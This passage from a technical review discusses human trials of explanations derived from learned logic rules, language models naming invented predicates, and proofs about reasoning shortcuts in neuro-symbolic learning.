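Neither the number of concepts nor the way the rules presented them had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty would mainly have shown up as extra time. Muggleton and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility counts only correct answers, so by that definition the versions with named concepts were about as comprehensible as the others, although they took more effort to read.

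These rules were simpler than logic programs, with no variables and no recursion. Each concept occurred only twice, so defining it separately saved just one repetition. In this respect, the rules were more like the grandfather program, where "parent" adds text, than the great-grandparent program, where it reduces eight clauses to three. Readers have to look up a definition only once, so the lookup is more likely to be worth the time the more often the program would otherwise repeat the same conditions.

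## Trials of whether learned rules teach people anything

A person can read a rule correctly and still gain nothing from it if the examples alone would have taught them as much. Michie's 1988 criteria, as King sets them out, account for this by distinguishing three kinds of learner. A weak learner makes better predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned in a way that makes people perform measurably better than if they had studied only the data. Any system that learns accurate rules and prints them is a strong learner, but only a trial with people can show that it is ultra-strong.

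The 2018 chemistry experiment was the first such trial. Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Bamberg have since run three more, on a board game, sorting, and finding faults in circuits.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, use Michie's criterion to define a measure of an explanation's effect. One group of people studies examples together with an explanation based on the learned rules, and another studies the examples alone. The effect is the first group's average accuracy on new cases minus the second group's. An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

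The researchers first tried noughts and crosses with undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and people recruited online, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and carry resource symbols. A player wins by taking a whole island or three of the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, though few people would notice.

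The rules came from MIPlain, a learner based on Metagol. People gave it predicates for making a move, for recognising a won board, and for counting a player's pairs. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. For positions that the first player, x, can win in two moves, MIPlain learned this program (with its variables renamed and its invented predicate called inv1):

```
win_2(Old,New) :- move(Old,New), inv1(New).
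inv1(Board) :- number_of_pairs(Board,x,2), number_of_pairs(Board,o,0).
```

The rule is to make a move that leaves x with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent then can't win at once and can block only one of the two pairs. To win in three moves, x makes one pair, the opponent has to block it, and x then follows the two-move rule. The three-move strategy takes seven clauses, including the two above.

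The researchers unfolded the program and turned it into captions for pictures of the board, such as "You obtain 2 pairs (Water, Fish) and opponent has no pair", so participants never saw these clauses or the invented predicate. Everyone learned what a pair was, answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions with the correct answers shown, and then answered rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. Only one group saw the captions during training. Of 90 people recruited online, the main analysis used 58 whose starting scores were near the average, 29 in each group.

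For wins in one move, the captions made no significant difference. For wins in two moves, the group with captions did better after training (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, both groups started at the same level, but the scores of the group with captions fell after training (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues conclude that these explanations left people worse off than no help, which is a strong claim for this kind of evidence. The paper shows the average scores only in a graph, and it is unclear whether the p-value of 0.005 compares the two groups or compares one group before and after training. Only a comparison between the groups would show harm as the researchers define it. A student sample showed no effect, but it had seven people in one group and two in the other.

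Some participants also described their strategies in writing. For wins in two moves, only 2 of 37 descriptions from online participants who had seen the captions were good, compared with 1 of 33 from those who hadn't. For wins in three moves, nobody wrote a good one. The captions seem to have helped people choose moves but helped few of them state the rule.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", which resembles Michie's earlier idea of programs that suit the limits of human memory and calculation. ILP researchers had already used such limits informally. One early system for chess endgames allowed seven clauses per predicate, give or take two, because psychologists had proposed a similar limit on short-term memory.

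The window has two conditions, one on size and one on mental effort. For the first, suppose a group of people can take in at most n clauses. Ai and colleagues conjecture that a rule will do harm if it comes from a space larger than Metagol's search-space bound for programs with n clauses. For the second, they conjecture that a rule brings no benefit unless applying it in the head takes less effort than working out the answer from more basic knowledge.

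They count symbols to estimate how much work a person must do to run a program. Each atom the person evaluates adds 1 for its predicate, 1 for each variable, and 1 for each character in a constant. A board with nine squares scores 10. Finding one legal move scores 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer (which contains the boards before and after the move), and 1 for success. They then compare the total for a whole strategy with the total for a program that uses as few supplied predicates as possible. In the Island Game, that program does not use the concept of a pair and has to look ahead through the opponent's replies.

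The table applies both conditions to the three strategies. The numbers of possible programs are based on the paper's settings of four metarules, two supplied predicates and two conditions per clause.

| Moves needed to win | Clauses | Possible programs | Cheaper to run than the basic program? | Reported effect of the captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 32 | no | none |
| Two | 2 | 1,024 | yes | beneficial |
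| Three | 7 | about 34 billion | yes | harmful |

Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for online participants and four for students, so only the three-move strategy is too large. The fit is perfect, but they estimated these limits from what participants wrote about the three-move strategy in the same experiment, so the limits were not predicted in advance. Three strategies are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as people no longer paying attention to the longest captions. The count of possible programs includes only the predicates for moves and pairs, not the invented ones.

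The limit depends on the group, so the same rule could help chemists and confuse doctors. King argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective of AI systems for science, and that these systems should adapt their teaching to what each scientist already knows.

### Merging before sorting

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* asks whether people, like learners that reuse their earlier definitions, benefit from learning concepts in the right order. A version of Metagol first learned merging, which combines two sorted rows into one, and then learned to sort. With its variables renamed, the sorting program is:

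```
sorter(Start,End) :- merger(Start,Next), sorter(Next,End).
sorter(Start,End) :- recycle_memory(Start,Next), sorter(Next,End).
sorter(Start,End) :- single_expr(Start,Next), single_expr(Next,End).
```

The program keeps merging rows, including those it has already merged, until only one is left. Without merger, the definition needs five clauses. Reusing merger raises the number of available predicates from six to eight but cuts the definition to three clauses, so the researchers' measure of the search space falls from 5 ln 6 (about 9.0) to 3 ln 8 (about 6.2). They conjectured that people who already understood merging would find sorting easier for the same reason.

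Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance scale that compared two fruits at a time. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average. About half learned merging first, and the others learned sorting first. In each group, about half the people saw explanations of merging based on Metagol's rules, and nobody saw explanations of sorting. The final test had eight rows of six to ten fruits, and the score measured how closely a person's order matched the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match.

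People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting, and they didn't strengthen the effect of the order. These are the approximate average sorting scores, calculated from the results that the paper gives for different strategies:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
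| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest average belongs to people who learned merging first and saw no explanations.

The paper instead bases its case for the explanations on the strategies people used. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used something like quick sort, an efficient method, rose from 7 in practice to 13 in the test (p = 0.031). Their quick-sort answers also scored higher than their other answers, 0.83 against 0.73 (p = 0.043). But the researchers picked out the strategy whose use had grown most in each group, which makes a low p-value more likely. People also chose their own strategies, so the higher scores may reflect more able people choosing quick sort. And in the group that learned merging first without explanations, the number using merge sort, another efficient method, rose from 2 to 9.

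Recency is a simpler possible explanation for the effect of the order than a smaller search space. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who had learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had spent time on merging since their sorting practice. The researchers acknowledge that recency may have contributed, but reply that people changed their strategies as well as remembering more. Giving everyone a second round of sorting practice just before the test would have shown whether recency caused the effect.

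The researchers count the explanations' failure to improve merging as support for the cognitive window. Metagol's merging rule was already the most basic solution, so running it saved no effort and should have brought no benefit. The support is weak, because a trial too small to detect a benefit would give the same result.

### Explanations written by language models

In both trials, people had written the templates that turned rules into captions. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*, used language models for this task. Active learning means choosing the question whose answer will be most informative. Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by supplying power at a test point and seeing whether a lamp came on. The best first test splits the suspect gates as evenly as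 possible. With eight suspects, a four-four split gives 1 bit of information, a two-six split 0.81 and a one-seven split 0.54. The researchers scored each choice this way, rescaling so that the best available test always earned 1.

The rules came from Hopper, which learns from failed programs as Popper does but can also pass one predicate to another. It learned five predicates. The first tests whether all of a gate's output passes through a given point, later ones divide the gates into two groups and compare the groups' sizes, and the last picks the best test. The paper calls these predicates invented, but people specified each one's name and arguments and the order in which Hopper learned them, so the predicates were taught in the same sense as Magiera and colleagues' arithmetic helpers.

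Two language models trained on code described the programs, and a third turned the descriptions into plain-English explanations with new names for the predicates. Three models then rated the explanations from 1 to 10, and rated them higher than the hand-written templates from the Island Game and the merging trial. But they also gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation whose method was wrong for circuits in general. The researchers therefore checked the top-rated quarter by hand before choosing one explanation for each of three lessons.

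The analysis included 144 of the 150 people recruited online. Forty learned without explanations, 62 saw the language models' explanations, and 42 saw short ones written by experts. All then answered 15 questions, five each about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. The preregistered main analysis found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Neither kind of explanation made the system an ultra-strong learner by Michie's standard.

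The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had started well. On circuits, those with expert explanations did better than those with none (p = 0.046) and better than those with the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. The language models' explanations were no better than none (p = 0.75). For lists, the advantage of expert explanations appeared among people who had started well and read slowly. For pipes, it appeared on difficult questions among those who had started well and read quickly. Because the subgroups differ from task to task, these results are only suggestions for a new trial, and the researchers call them exploratory. The split also used scores from the first trial, which, as the paper describes the procedure, came after the lessons, so the explanations could already have affected who counted as starting well.

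Ai, Langer and colleagues attribute the difference to length and complexity. The expert explanation for the third lesson is to choose the test whose smaller group is largest, and it has fewer than 40 words. The language model's version has more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator".

Accuracy may matter too, because the language model's explanation for the second lesson appears to be wrong for circuits with branches. Suppose gate 1 feeds gate 3 through the test cable, gate 2 feeds gate 3 directly, and gate 3, which needs power from both inputs, feeds the lamp. If powering the test cable lights the lamp, gates 2 and 3 must be working, and the fault is in gate 1. But according to the explanation, a gate powered by both the test point and another source may still be faulty, which wrongly includes gate 3. The expert version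 correctly sorts the gates by where their output goes. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of long explanations from the effect of a mistaken one. The language models also date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could write.

### Applying the window to invented predicates and recursion

None of the three trials compared explanations with and without an invented predicate, so the window's implications for such predicates are only inferred. By the size condition, "parent" should be worth inventing for great-grandparent, where it shrinks the search space, but not for grandparent, where it makes the space larger. The 2018 reading experiment supports this only weakly, because the benefit it found on great-grandparent was not statistically significant.

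The effort of running the program depends on how the reader treats the new predicate. With one-letter names for people, each use of inv adds an atom that scores 3 on the effort measure. Checking a great-grandparent uses inv three times, which adds 9 even if the reader picks the right clause each time. But a reader of the longer program, which lacks inv, may have to try up to eight clauses. Someone who recognises inv as "parent" can skip its definition and save more effort. Lage and colleagues, who had wrongly expected named concepts to speed readers up, describe the same trade-off between a shorter text and an extra idea to process.

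The Island Game comes closest to a test. Its concept of a pair replaced a search through the opponent's replies with a quick count, as a good invented predicate should. But people supplied that concept to the learner and taught it to every participant before the questions began. The calculation of the effort needed to apply the rules also treats counting pairs as a single step, which is reasonable only for someone who already knows how to count them. If the same holds for invented predicates, readers would need to learn each one, with examples, before meeting the rules that use it. The merging trial gives this idea some support, though people chose that concept too.

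Recursive rules easily meet the size condition, since the definition of reachable has only two clauses, but the work of running them can grow without limit. Each edge on a path adds at least one atom for reachable and one for edge, or 6 symbols with one-letter names, so a path of ten edges takes at least 60. On a drawn network, a person can simply follow the lines with a finger, so the window implies that the rule would not help them, however short it is. The low scores on "ancestor" in 2018 are consistent with this, but that experiment always presented "ancestor" last.

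The later trials don't settle the question. Metagol's definition of merging contains an invented recursive predicate, but participants saw only its individual steps, worked through with pictures of fruit. The researchers also chose an iterative version of merge sort because they expected beginners to find recursion unfamiliar. In the circuit trial, the expert explanations expressed a recursive definition in ordinary words, as an instruction to repeat a step until no more gates could be added. No group received a version without the repetition, so the trial can't show whether the repetition made the explanation harder to use.

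## Language models as namers of invented predicates

Gentili and colleagues asked language models to replace placeholders such as inv1 with meaningful names, a smaller task than writing whole explanations, as the models had to do in the circuit trial. Good names might help readers, since students in the 2018 reading trial who named a relation correctly also applied it more accurately. Renaming a predicate doesn't change what the program computes, so testing the program can't reveal a wrong name.

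*LILO* (2023) had already used a language model in this way, to name functions in a growing library. The model gave the name vowel_regex to an expression that matches a, e, i, o or u. The library could then define a consonant as anything that vowel_regex doesn't match. This definition works for text that contains only letters, but it would also classify a digit or a space as a consonant.

### The renaming study

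Gentili and colleagues' method has three steps.

1. Seven models each read the rules and propose one name for every placeholder. They do this three times.
2. Each model picks the best of its own proposals.
3. Four of the models act as judges. They give a name 1 if it is correct and precise, 0.5 if it is correct but imprecise or too general, and 0 if it is wrong. The name with the highest total wins.

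The researchers wrote most of the rules by hand and then hid the names. The test had one rule about co-authors, five family relations and 16 arithmetic predicates. Another four predicates appeared only in the conditions of a rule, so a model had to infer their meaning from their use. Two of these were g and h in this rule:

```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) :-
    g(X,Y,V), greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W), h(V,W,Z).
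```

Here g multiplies and h divides. For 4 and 6, g gives 24, and h divides that by their greatest common divisor, 2, to give 12. The table shows how many names the researchers accepted as correct.

| Model | Family (of 5) | Arithmetic (of 16) | Seen only in use (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Command R+ | 5 | 12 | 1 |
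| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Falcon3 (7 billion) | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| FalconMamba (7 billion) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All seven models found an acceptable name for "co-authors". The larger models did well on the family relations, while the three small ones made some serious mistakes. Llama, for example, named the predicate for even numbers is_odd and the one for odd numbers is_even. Asking the small models about one arithmetic predicate at a time, with the earlier ones already named, raised FalconMamba's score from 0 to 11 but lowered Falcon3's from 12 to 10 and Llama's from 9 to 8.

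The hardest arithmetic predicate meant "is a divisor of". Three models proposed some form of "divisible", which reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but is not divisible by 12. o3-mini proposed "divides", which the researchers counted as wrong even though it normally means the same as "is a divisor of".

They also hid 24 names in a set of chemical definitions from the Mutagenesis data and reported the names that GPT-4o and o3-mini proposed. Some were close to the originals, such as benzene_ring for benzene. For most of the others, the researchers said it was hard to tell whether the names were meaningful and that an expert should decide. In at least one case, the printed definition is enough to judge the names. The predicate ring6 finds rings of six atoms and lists the types of their bonds, without requiring any particular type. GPT-4o called it aromatic_hexagonal_bond_pattern.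 Aromatic rings have a special kind of shared bonding, so this name wrongly excludes rings such as cyclohexane, which has only single bonds. The name from o3-mini, six_membered_ring_structure, fits the definition.

These tests took place between January and August 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### Model judges and human judges

Fourteen people scored the same proposed names as the model judges, except those for the chemical rules and for a program learned by Popper. Gentili and colleagues report that people and models agreed in most cases. Their published scores cover 26 predicates that both groups judged. For ten of these, the researchers considered every proposed name correct. For the other 16, people gave the highest score to a correct name every time, and the models did so 13 times.

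The models failed only on "is a divisor of" and on g and h in the rule above. For g, they preferred findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate to "multiply". That name describes where the result is used rather than what the predicate does, so it would help little in another program. People rated computeProduct 0.82 on average and the longer name 0.32.

The judges also scored names they had proposed themselves. For the missing predicate in a rule about cousins, Command R+ gave its own proposal, different_parents, a 1 and "siblings" a 0. Gemini also gave different_parents a 1, so self-preference can't fully explain the mistake. Of the 14 people, four mistakenly gave "ancestor" full marks as a name for "parent", and another four gave it half marks. Averaging hid these disagreements because everyone gave "parent" full marks.

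### When a plausible name is wrong

Most of this study tested whether models could recover a name that a person had removed. Of its 51 hidden predicates, only one came from a learner. The researchers had Popper learn which places one can reach by ordinary roads and one-way streets, and it produced this program (with the variables renamed):

```
inv1(X,Y) :- road(X,Y).
inv1(X,Y) :- one_way(X,Y).
reachable(X,Y) :- inv1(X,Y).
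reachable(X,Y) :- reachable(Z,Y), inv1(X,Z).
```

The researchers designed the task to make Popper invent a predicate for a single step, so even this predicate had an expected meaning. GPT-5, which had replaced the two earlier OpenAI models by then, proposed direct_connection. Gemini proposed directly_connected, and Command R+ and Llama proposed is_connected. The researchers accepted all three names, and the model judges gave each an average score of 0.83.

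The names do not fit equally well. Suppose an ordinary road joins a and b, with a fact for each direction, and a one-way street leads from b to c. In everyday use, "connected" usually applies in both directions and allows stops along the way, while "directly connected" rules out only the stops. People who read the names like this would expect the following:

| From, to | inv1 | "is connected" | "directly connected" |
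|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | true | true | true |
| b, a | true | true | true |
| b, c | true | true | true |
| c, b | false | true | true |
| a, c | false | true | false |
| c, a | false | true | false |

The name "directly connected" leads to one mistake, "is connected" leads to three, and a name such as one_step_to would lead to none. The renaming method would not reveal this difference, because the models propose and judge names by reading the rules, and no step compares a name with the cases where the predicate is true.

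Some invented predicates have no suitable short name. NeSy-π's inv_pred2, for example, accepts some pairs of the same colour but also a blue sphere followed by anything. A model might call it same_colour, a plausible name that is wrong for a blue sphere followed by a pink cube. Gentili and colleagues' prompt asked for exactly one "general and meaningful" name for each predicate and did not offer the option of answering that no name fits. When no name fits, a placeholder may be better because it prompts the reader to check the definition.

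Experiments on ordinary computer code support this preference. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two descriptions matched a piece of code. They then replaced the names in the code with placeholders, or with names from an unrelated program that the other description matched. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and 99% with placeholders, but only 76% with the misleading names. Two other models showed almost the same pattern, but the oldest, GPT-3.5, also lost accuracy with placeholders. Many names in the code were wrong at once, so this was a harsher test than one badly named predicate, and newer models may cope better. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which misleading cues in code gave human programmers a false first impression.

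### Predicting cases from the name alone

A simple way to test a name is to hide the predicate's definition, ask people or models when the predicate should be true, and check their answers by running the program. The test should include cases that distinguish similar names, such as travelling the wrong way along a one-way street. One case is often enough to expose a wrong name. For example, two models gave the name is_integer to an arithmetic predicate that is true of any number, including 2.5.

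Researchers who study the internals of language models already use tests like this. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to respond to particular content, and have a language model label each one from the text that activates it most strongly. Like neural predicates, features have no written definition. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, treated these labels as predictions and selected features that had labels about meaning and responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. On the same sentences in Serbian, the features failed to respond up to four times as often as on English rewordings, and the labels did not indicate this. A name for an invented predicate therefore needs testing on kinds of cases that the person or model naming it didn't see. The same applies when a vision-language model names predicates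 for a robot.

A high score in such a test can also be meaningless. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test in which a model reads a feature's label and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. In most of the positive examples, the feature's strongest response was to the middle word. By Chen's reconstruction of the marks, a rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked scored 97.9%, while the language models that read the labels scored 83.8%. (Both figures average the accuracy on positive and negative examples.)

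The remedy is to repeat the test without the name, or with a name taken from another predicate, and see how far the score drops. In the road example, someone who answers "true" every time without seeing a name gets three of the six cases right. The name "is connected" gets the same score, so it adds nothing on these cases. Chen built new passages in which a word's position gave no clues. On these passages, one model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the features' real activity when it was given the right labels, and at 0.01 when the labels were shuffled.

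### The wider claim about predicate invention

Naming a finished predicate is easier than inventing a useful one, and some researchers expect language models to help with both. King argues that they "substantially improve the prospects" of predicate invention because they contain enough knowledge of language and science to generate candidate names and definitions for patterns in data. But he calls the claim that they solve the problem "a research programme rather than a completed result". Logical checks can show that a new predicate is consistent with a system's existing assumptions, but it takes experiments to show that the predicate matches a real regularity in nature.

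As evidence, King cites the poker experiment by Yu and colleagues. When the cards had no fixed slots, Aleph learned nothing by itself, but it found the right rule in 58% of trials when it was given unchecked predicates proposed by language models. The figure rose to 73% when the models criticised their own proposals and to 80% when they were given the results of running the proposals in Prolog. This is strong evidence that the models can propose useful definitions, at least for these nine concepts. Yu and colleagues did not score the predicates' names separately.

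The models could also reuse predicates from earlier tasks, which they received as a list of names and definitions. Without this list, the success rate fell from 80% to 67%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' ability to judge which earlier predicates are relevant, but the list always gave names and definitions together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

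Their printed results include names that could mislead a reader. The predicate has_consecutive_ranks requires the highest card to be exactly four above the lowest, with no repeats. Since an ace counts as 1, the predicate is false of 10, jack, queen, king and ace, which any poker player would call consecutive. Aleph found the exception and added a separate clause for it to the rule for a straight, but the invented predicate kept its name. Another rule is:

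```
one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
```

The invented name is accurate here, because the predicate is true whenever two cards have the same rank. But three kings and two sevens also satisfy it, so the rule classifies a full house as one pair. This error could not show up in the examples, because Yu and colleagues took the negative examples for each concept only from lower-ranking hands, and no hand that ranks below one pair has a repeated rank. The rule works in a procedure that checks for higher hands first, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a definition of exactly one pair.

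A November 2026 test suggests that newer language models depend little on predicate names when they write rules. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, replaced Popper's constraint solver with a language model and kept Prolog to test each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 standard ILP problems in the test, both with the original predicate names and with placeholders. Replacing the names with placeholders raised the average number of rounds from 1.4–1.7 to 1.9–2.6.

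Benterki and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models reason from the structure of a problem. The result is encouraging for renaming, because working out what an unnamed predicate does is a large part of naming it, although the models did not have to name anything. But a model may still recognise a familiar problem when the names are hidden. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the model failed to recognise poker when the cards were disguised as trains, but recognised it immediately when generic labels such as X1 and X2 replaced the words for suit and rank. The 30 problems come from a public collection, so the models may have recognised some of them too.

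*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a related risk. Systems that use pre-trained models to name concepts inside neural networks may inherit those models' mistaken associations along with their useful knowledge. The risk is probably greatest for the concepts that King most wants machines to invent. Concepts such as "parent" and "flush" already have suitable names, but a new scientific concept does not, and the nearest familiar word may lead readers to overlook what is new about it.

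## Proofs about when learned concepts can differ from the intended ones

A system that learns its neural predicates and its rules together can get both wrong in ways that cancel out. For example, ∂ILP learned "predecessor" by treating an image of n as 9 − n and using the successor relation.

The same experiments produced two milder cases. When the task was to recognise zero, ∂ILP matched images of zero with the number 0 but spread its predictions over many numbers for every other image, since the task never required it to distinguish a 4 from a 7. When the task was to judge whether two images showed the same digit, it could match images of 1 with the number 2 and vice versa. For small tasks like these, one can work out in advance how many ways of matching images with numbers fit the labels.

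### Counting the readings that fit

A reading is a table that assigns one number from 0 to 9 to the images of each digit. There are 10^10 readings, and the intended one assigns 0 to images of 0, 1 to images of 1, and so on. If the labels give only parity, and the system has a fixed, correct rule for which numbers are even, images of 0 can count as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 without causing a wrong answer. Every digit has five such choices, so 5^10 readings fit the labels perfectly.

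The other tasks work the same way, assuming that one network handles both images in a pair and that the training data include every pair of digits.

| What the labels tell the system | Rule | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the image shows an even number | fixed | 5^10 = 9,765,625 |
| Whether the image shows zero | fixed | 9^9 = 387,420,489 |
| Whether two images show the same digit | fixed | 10! = 3,628,800 |
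| Whether the second image shows the next number | fixed | 1 |
| Whether the second image shows the next number | direction learned | 2 |

When the rule for "next number" is fixed, the nine pairs from (0,1) to (8,9) allow only the intended assignment of numbers. The assigned number must increase by one at each of the nine steps, and because only ten numbers are available, it must start at 0.

If the system also has to learn the direction of the rule, it can test whether the second number is one more or one less than the first. With "one less", the assigned number must fall by one at each step, so it must start at 9, and the digit n is read as 9 − n. The only other solution is the correct reading, n, but ∂ILP found 9 − n. A single labelled image would have been enough to rule out one of the two, since no digit equals nine minus itself.

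### Reasoning shortcuts, with the rule fixed

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut for systems that receive their rule in advance. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, such as the two digits in a pair of images. Let α(g) be the concepts that the network outputs for such inputs, averaged over all of them. Let β be the system's rule for getting from concepts to a label, and β* the correct rule. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if some network that the system could learn produces it, and

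```
α is not the identity, and
β(α(g)) = β*(g)  for every g that occurs in training
```

In words, the concepts are wrong somewhere and the training labels come out right everywhere.

In the running example, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Three of the four combinations of these concepts mean "stop". A network can interpret each of those three as any of the three and still produce the correct action, so 3^3 = 27 interpretations are possible, and all but the intended one are shortcuts. One shortcut treats every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops, but the explanation for stopping is a red light that isn't there. If the network is later reused in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will fail to stop for pedestrians because it classifies them as red lights.

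More generally, if M combinations of concepts share a label, they multiply the number of readings that fit the data by M^M. More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because all 27 of the car's readings fit even when the data include all four combinations.

The number of shortcuts depends on the network's design. For example, suppose pairs of binary digits are labelled by whether the two digits differ. If one network processes both digits together, 16 readings fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the system applies the same network to each digit separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

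### Joint reasoning shortcuts, with the rule learned

∂ILP's 9 − n solution doesn't fit this definition, because there the rule was learned too. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended the theory to such systems. They first define what it means for a reading and a rule to be right together. A pair (α, β) has the intended semantics if there is a renaming ψ such that

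```
α(g) = ψ(g)         for all true concepts g
β(c) = β*(ψ⁻¹(c))   for all learned concepts c
```

The renaming may exchange the values of each concept one for one and reorder the concepts. The second line requires the learned rule to undo the renaming and then apply the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair that predicts the training labels perfectly but doesn't have the intended semantics.

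Bortolotti and colleagues give an example in which both the learned concepts and the learned rule are wrong. A system sees two digits and must judge whether their sum is odd. The training data includes (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) pairs, but no (even, odd) pairs. The system can learn to output 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, then subtract the second output from the first. This gives the correct answers of 0, 0 and 1 on the three kinds of training pair, but for a 2 followed by a 3 it gives −1 instead of 1. Renaming the concepts can't fix this solution, because the network has merged five digits into each concept and the rule can't separate them.

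Learning the rule greatly increases the number of shortcuts, though the raw counts overstate the increase. For the sum task with every pair of digits from a set of four, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when it is learned. (Their text gives the digits as 0 to 4, but the counts fit four digits, not five.) Most of the increase comes from unused entries in the rule's truth table. If the network outputs only two of its four possible numbers, the rule uses four of the 16 entries, and there are 2^12 = 4,096 ways to fill in the rest. When they treat rules that differ only in unused entries as the same, the count drops from 111,000 to about 127. With eight digits, there are about 262,000 shortcuts for the fixed rule, 5 × 10^20 for the learned rule, and 4.2 million for the learned rule without the duplicates.

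### Why a renaming counts as harmless

By Bortolotti and colleagues' definition, ∂ILP's 9 − n solution has the intended semantics and is therefore not a joint shortcut, even though it maps an image of 3 to 6. The solution renames each digit by ψ(n) = 9 − n, and swapping "one more" for "one less" exactly undoes the renaming.

There is good reason to accept learned concepts that differ from the intended ones only in name, since nothing in the training data mentions those names. The models studied output something like "concept 7", and people work out afterwards what it corresponds to by comparing the outputs with labelled examples. If the learned concepts are a one-for-one renaming of the true ones, this comparison recovers the correspondence exactly, and the learned rule is correct once the names are corrected. Renaming cannot fix a network that has merged several digits into one concept.

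In ∂ILP, though, the numbers already have meanings from the background facts, where 6 is the number after 5. A person who reads the printed rule will assume that 6 means six, so the renaming will mislead them unless they first check the numbers against labelled images. The renaming also causes errors when the network is used without the rule that compensates for it. Combined with ordinary addition, the network would add a picture of 3 and a picture of 4 to get 6 + 5 = 11.

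The two definitions can therefore classify the same model differently. If a model swaps 1 and 2 in the "same digit" task, the swap is a reasoning shortcut when the rule is fixed, because the learned concepts differ from the named ones. When the rule is learned, the swap is a renaming, because whether two digits are the same doesn't depend on what they are called.

### The main theorem

A network can mix different readings of a concept. ∂ILP did this with digits other than zero, and a network could also treat some images of a 4 as 4 and others as 6. There are infinitely many such mixtures, so they cannot all be listed. A shortcut is deterministic if each combination of true concepts always gives the same learned concepts, with certainty, and the learned rule also gives a single label with certainty. There are only finitely many deterministic shortcuts, and Bortolotti and colleagues prove that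 checking those is enough. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcut, then it has no joint shortcuts of any kind, and every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. Every input determines its true concepts, so no image could be either a 1 or a 7.
2. The true concepts determine the label.
3. Hedging between two sets of concepts that lead to different labels always leaves the model less sure of its answer than the better of the two would alone. Bortolotti and colleagues call this extremality.

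For the third assumption, suppose a model that judges parity gives an image a 0.6 probability of being a 2 and a 0.4 probability of being a 3. If it adds up the probabilities of the numbers that lead to each label, "even" gets 0.6, whereas a definite 2 would have given it 1. Splitting the probability between 2 and 4 would still give "even" 1, but the assumption doesn't cover that case because both numbers have the same label.

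In outline, the proof starts from the first two assumptions, under which the best possible model gives every correct training label a probability of 1, so its rule must be definite. Any non-deterministic network is a weighted mixture of deterministic readings. If the task has no deterministic shortcut, every other reading that could be mixed in with this rule gives a wrong label for at least one combination in the training data. For that combination, the network either outputs the wrong concepts on some share of the inputs and gets those labels wrong, or it splits its probability between concepts on single inputs, and extremality keeps its confidence in the correct label below 1. Both fit the data worse than the best possible model does, so the best model can't be a mixture.

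The 2025 paper states the third assumption with "no larger than", but the proof needs "smaller than", which is how Marconato and colleagues state it. For example, a system that picks the most probable number and ignores the rest satisfies the weaker wording. If it puts 0.6 on the right number and 0.4 on a wrong one, it answers with complete confidence and is always correct, yet its concepts are not the intended ones. Systems that add up probabilities satisfy the stricter version. For the common design in which a single layer of weights turns concepts into labels, Bortolotti and colleagues prove the stricter version only under extra conditions on those weights.

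### What the theorem demands of the training data

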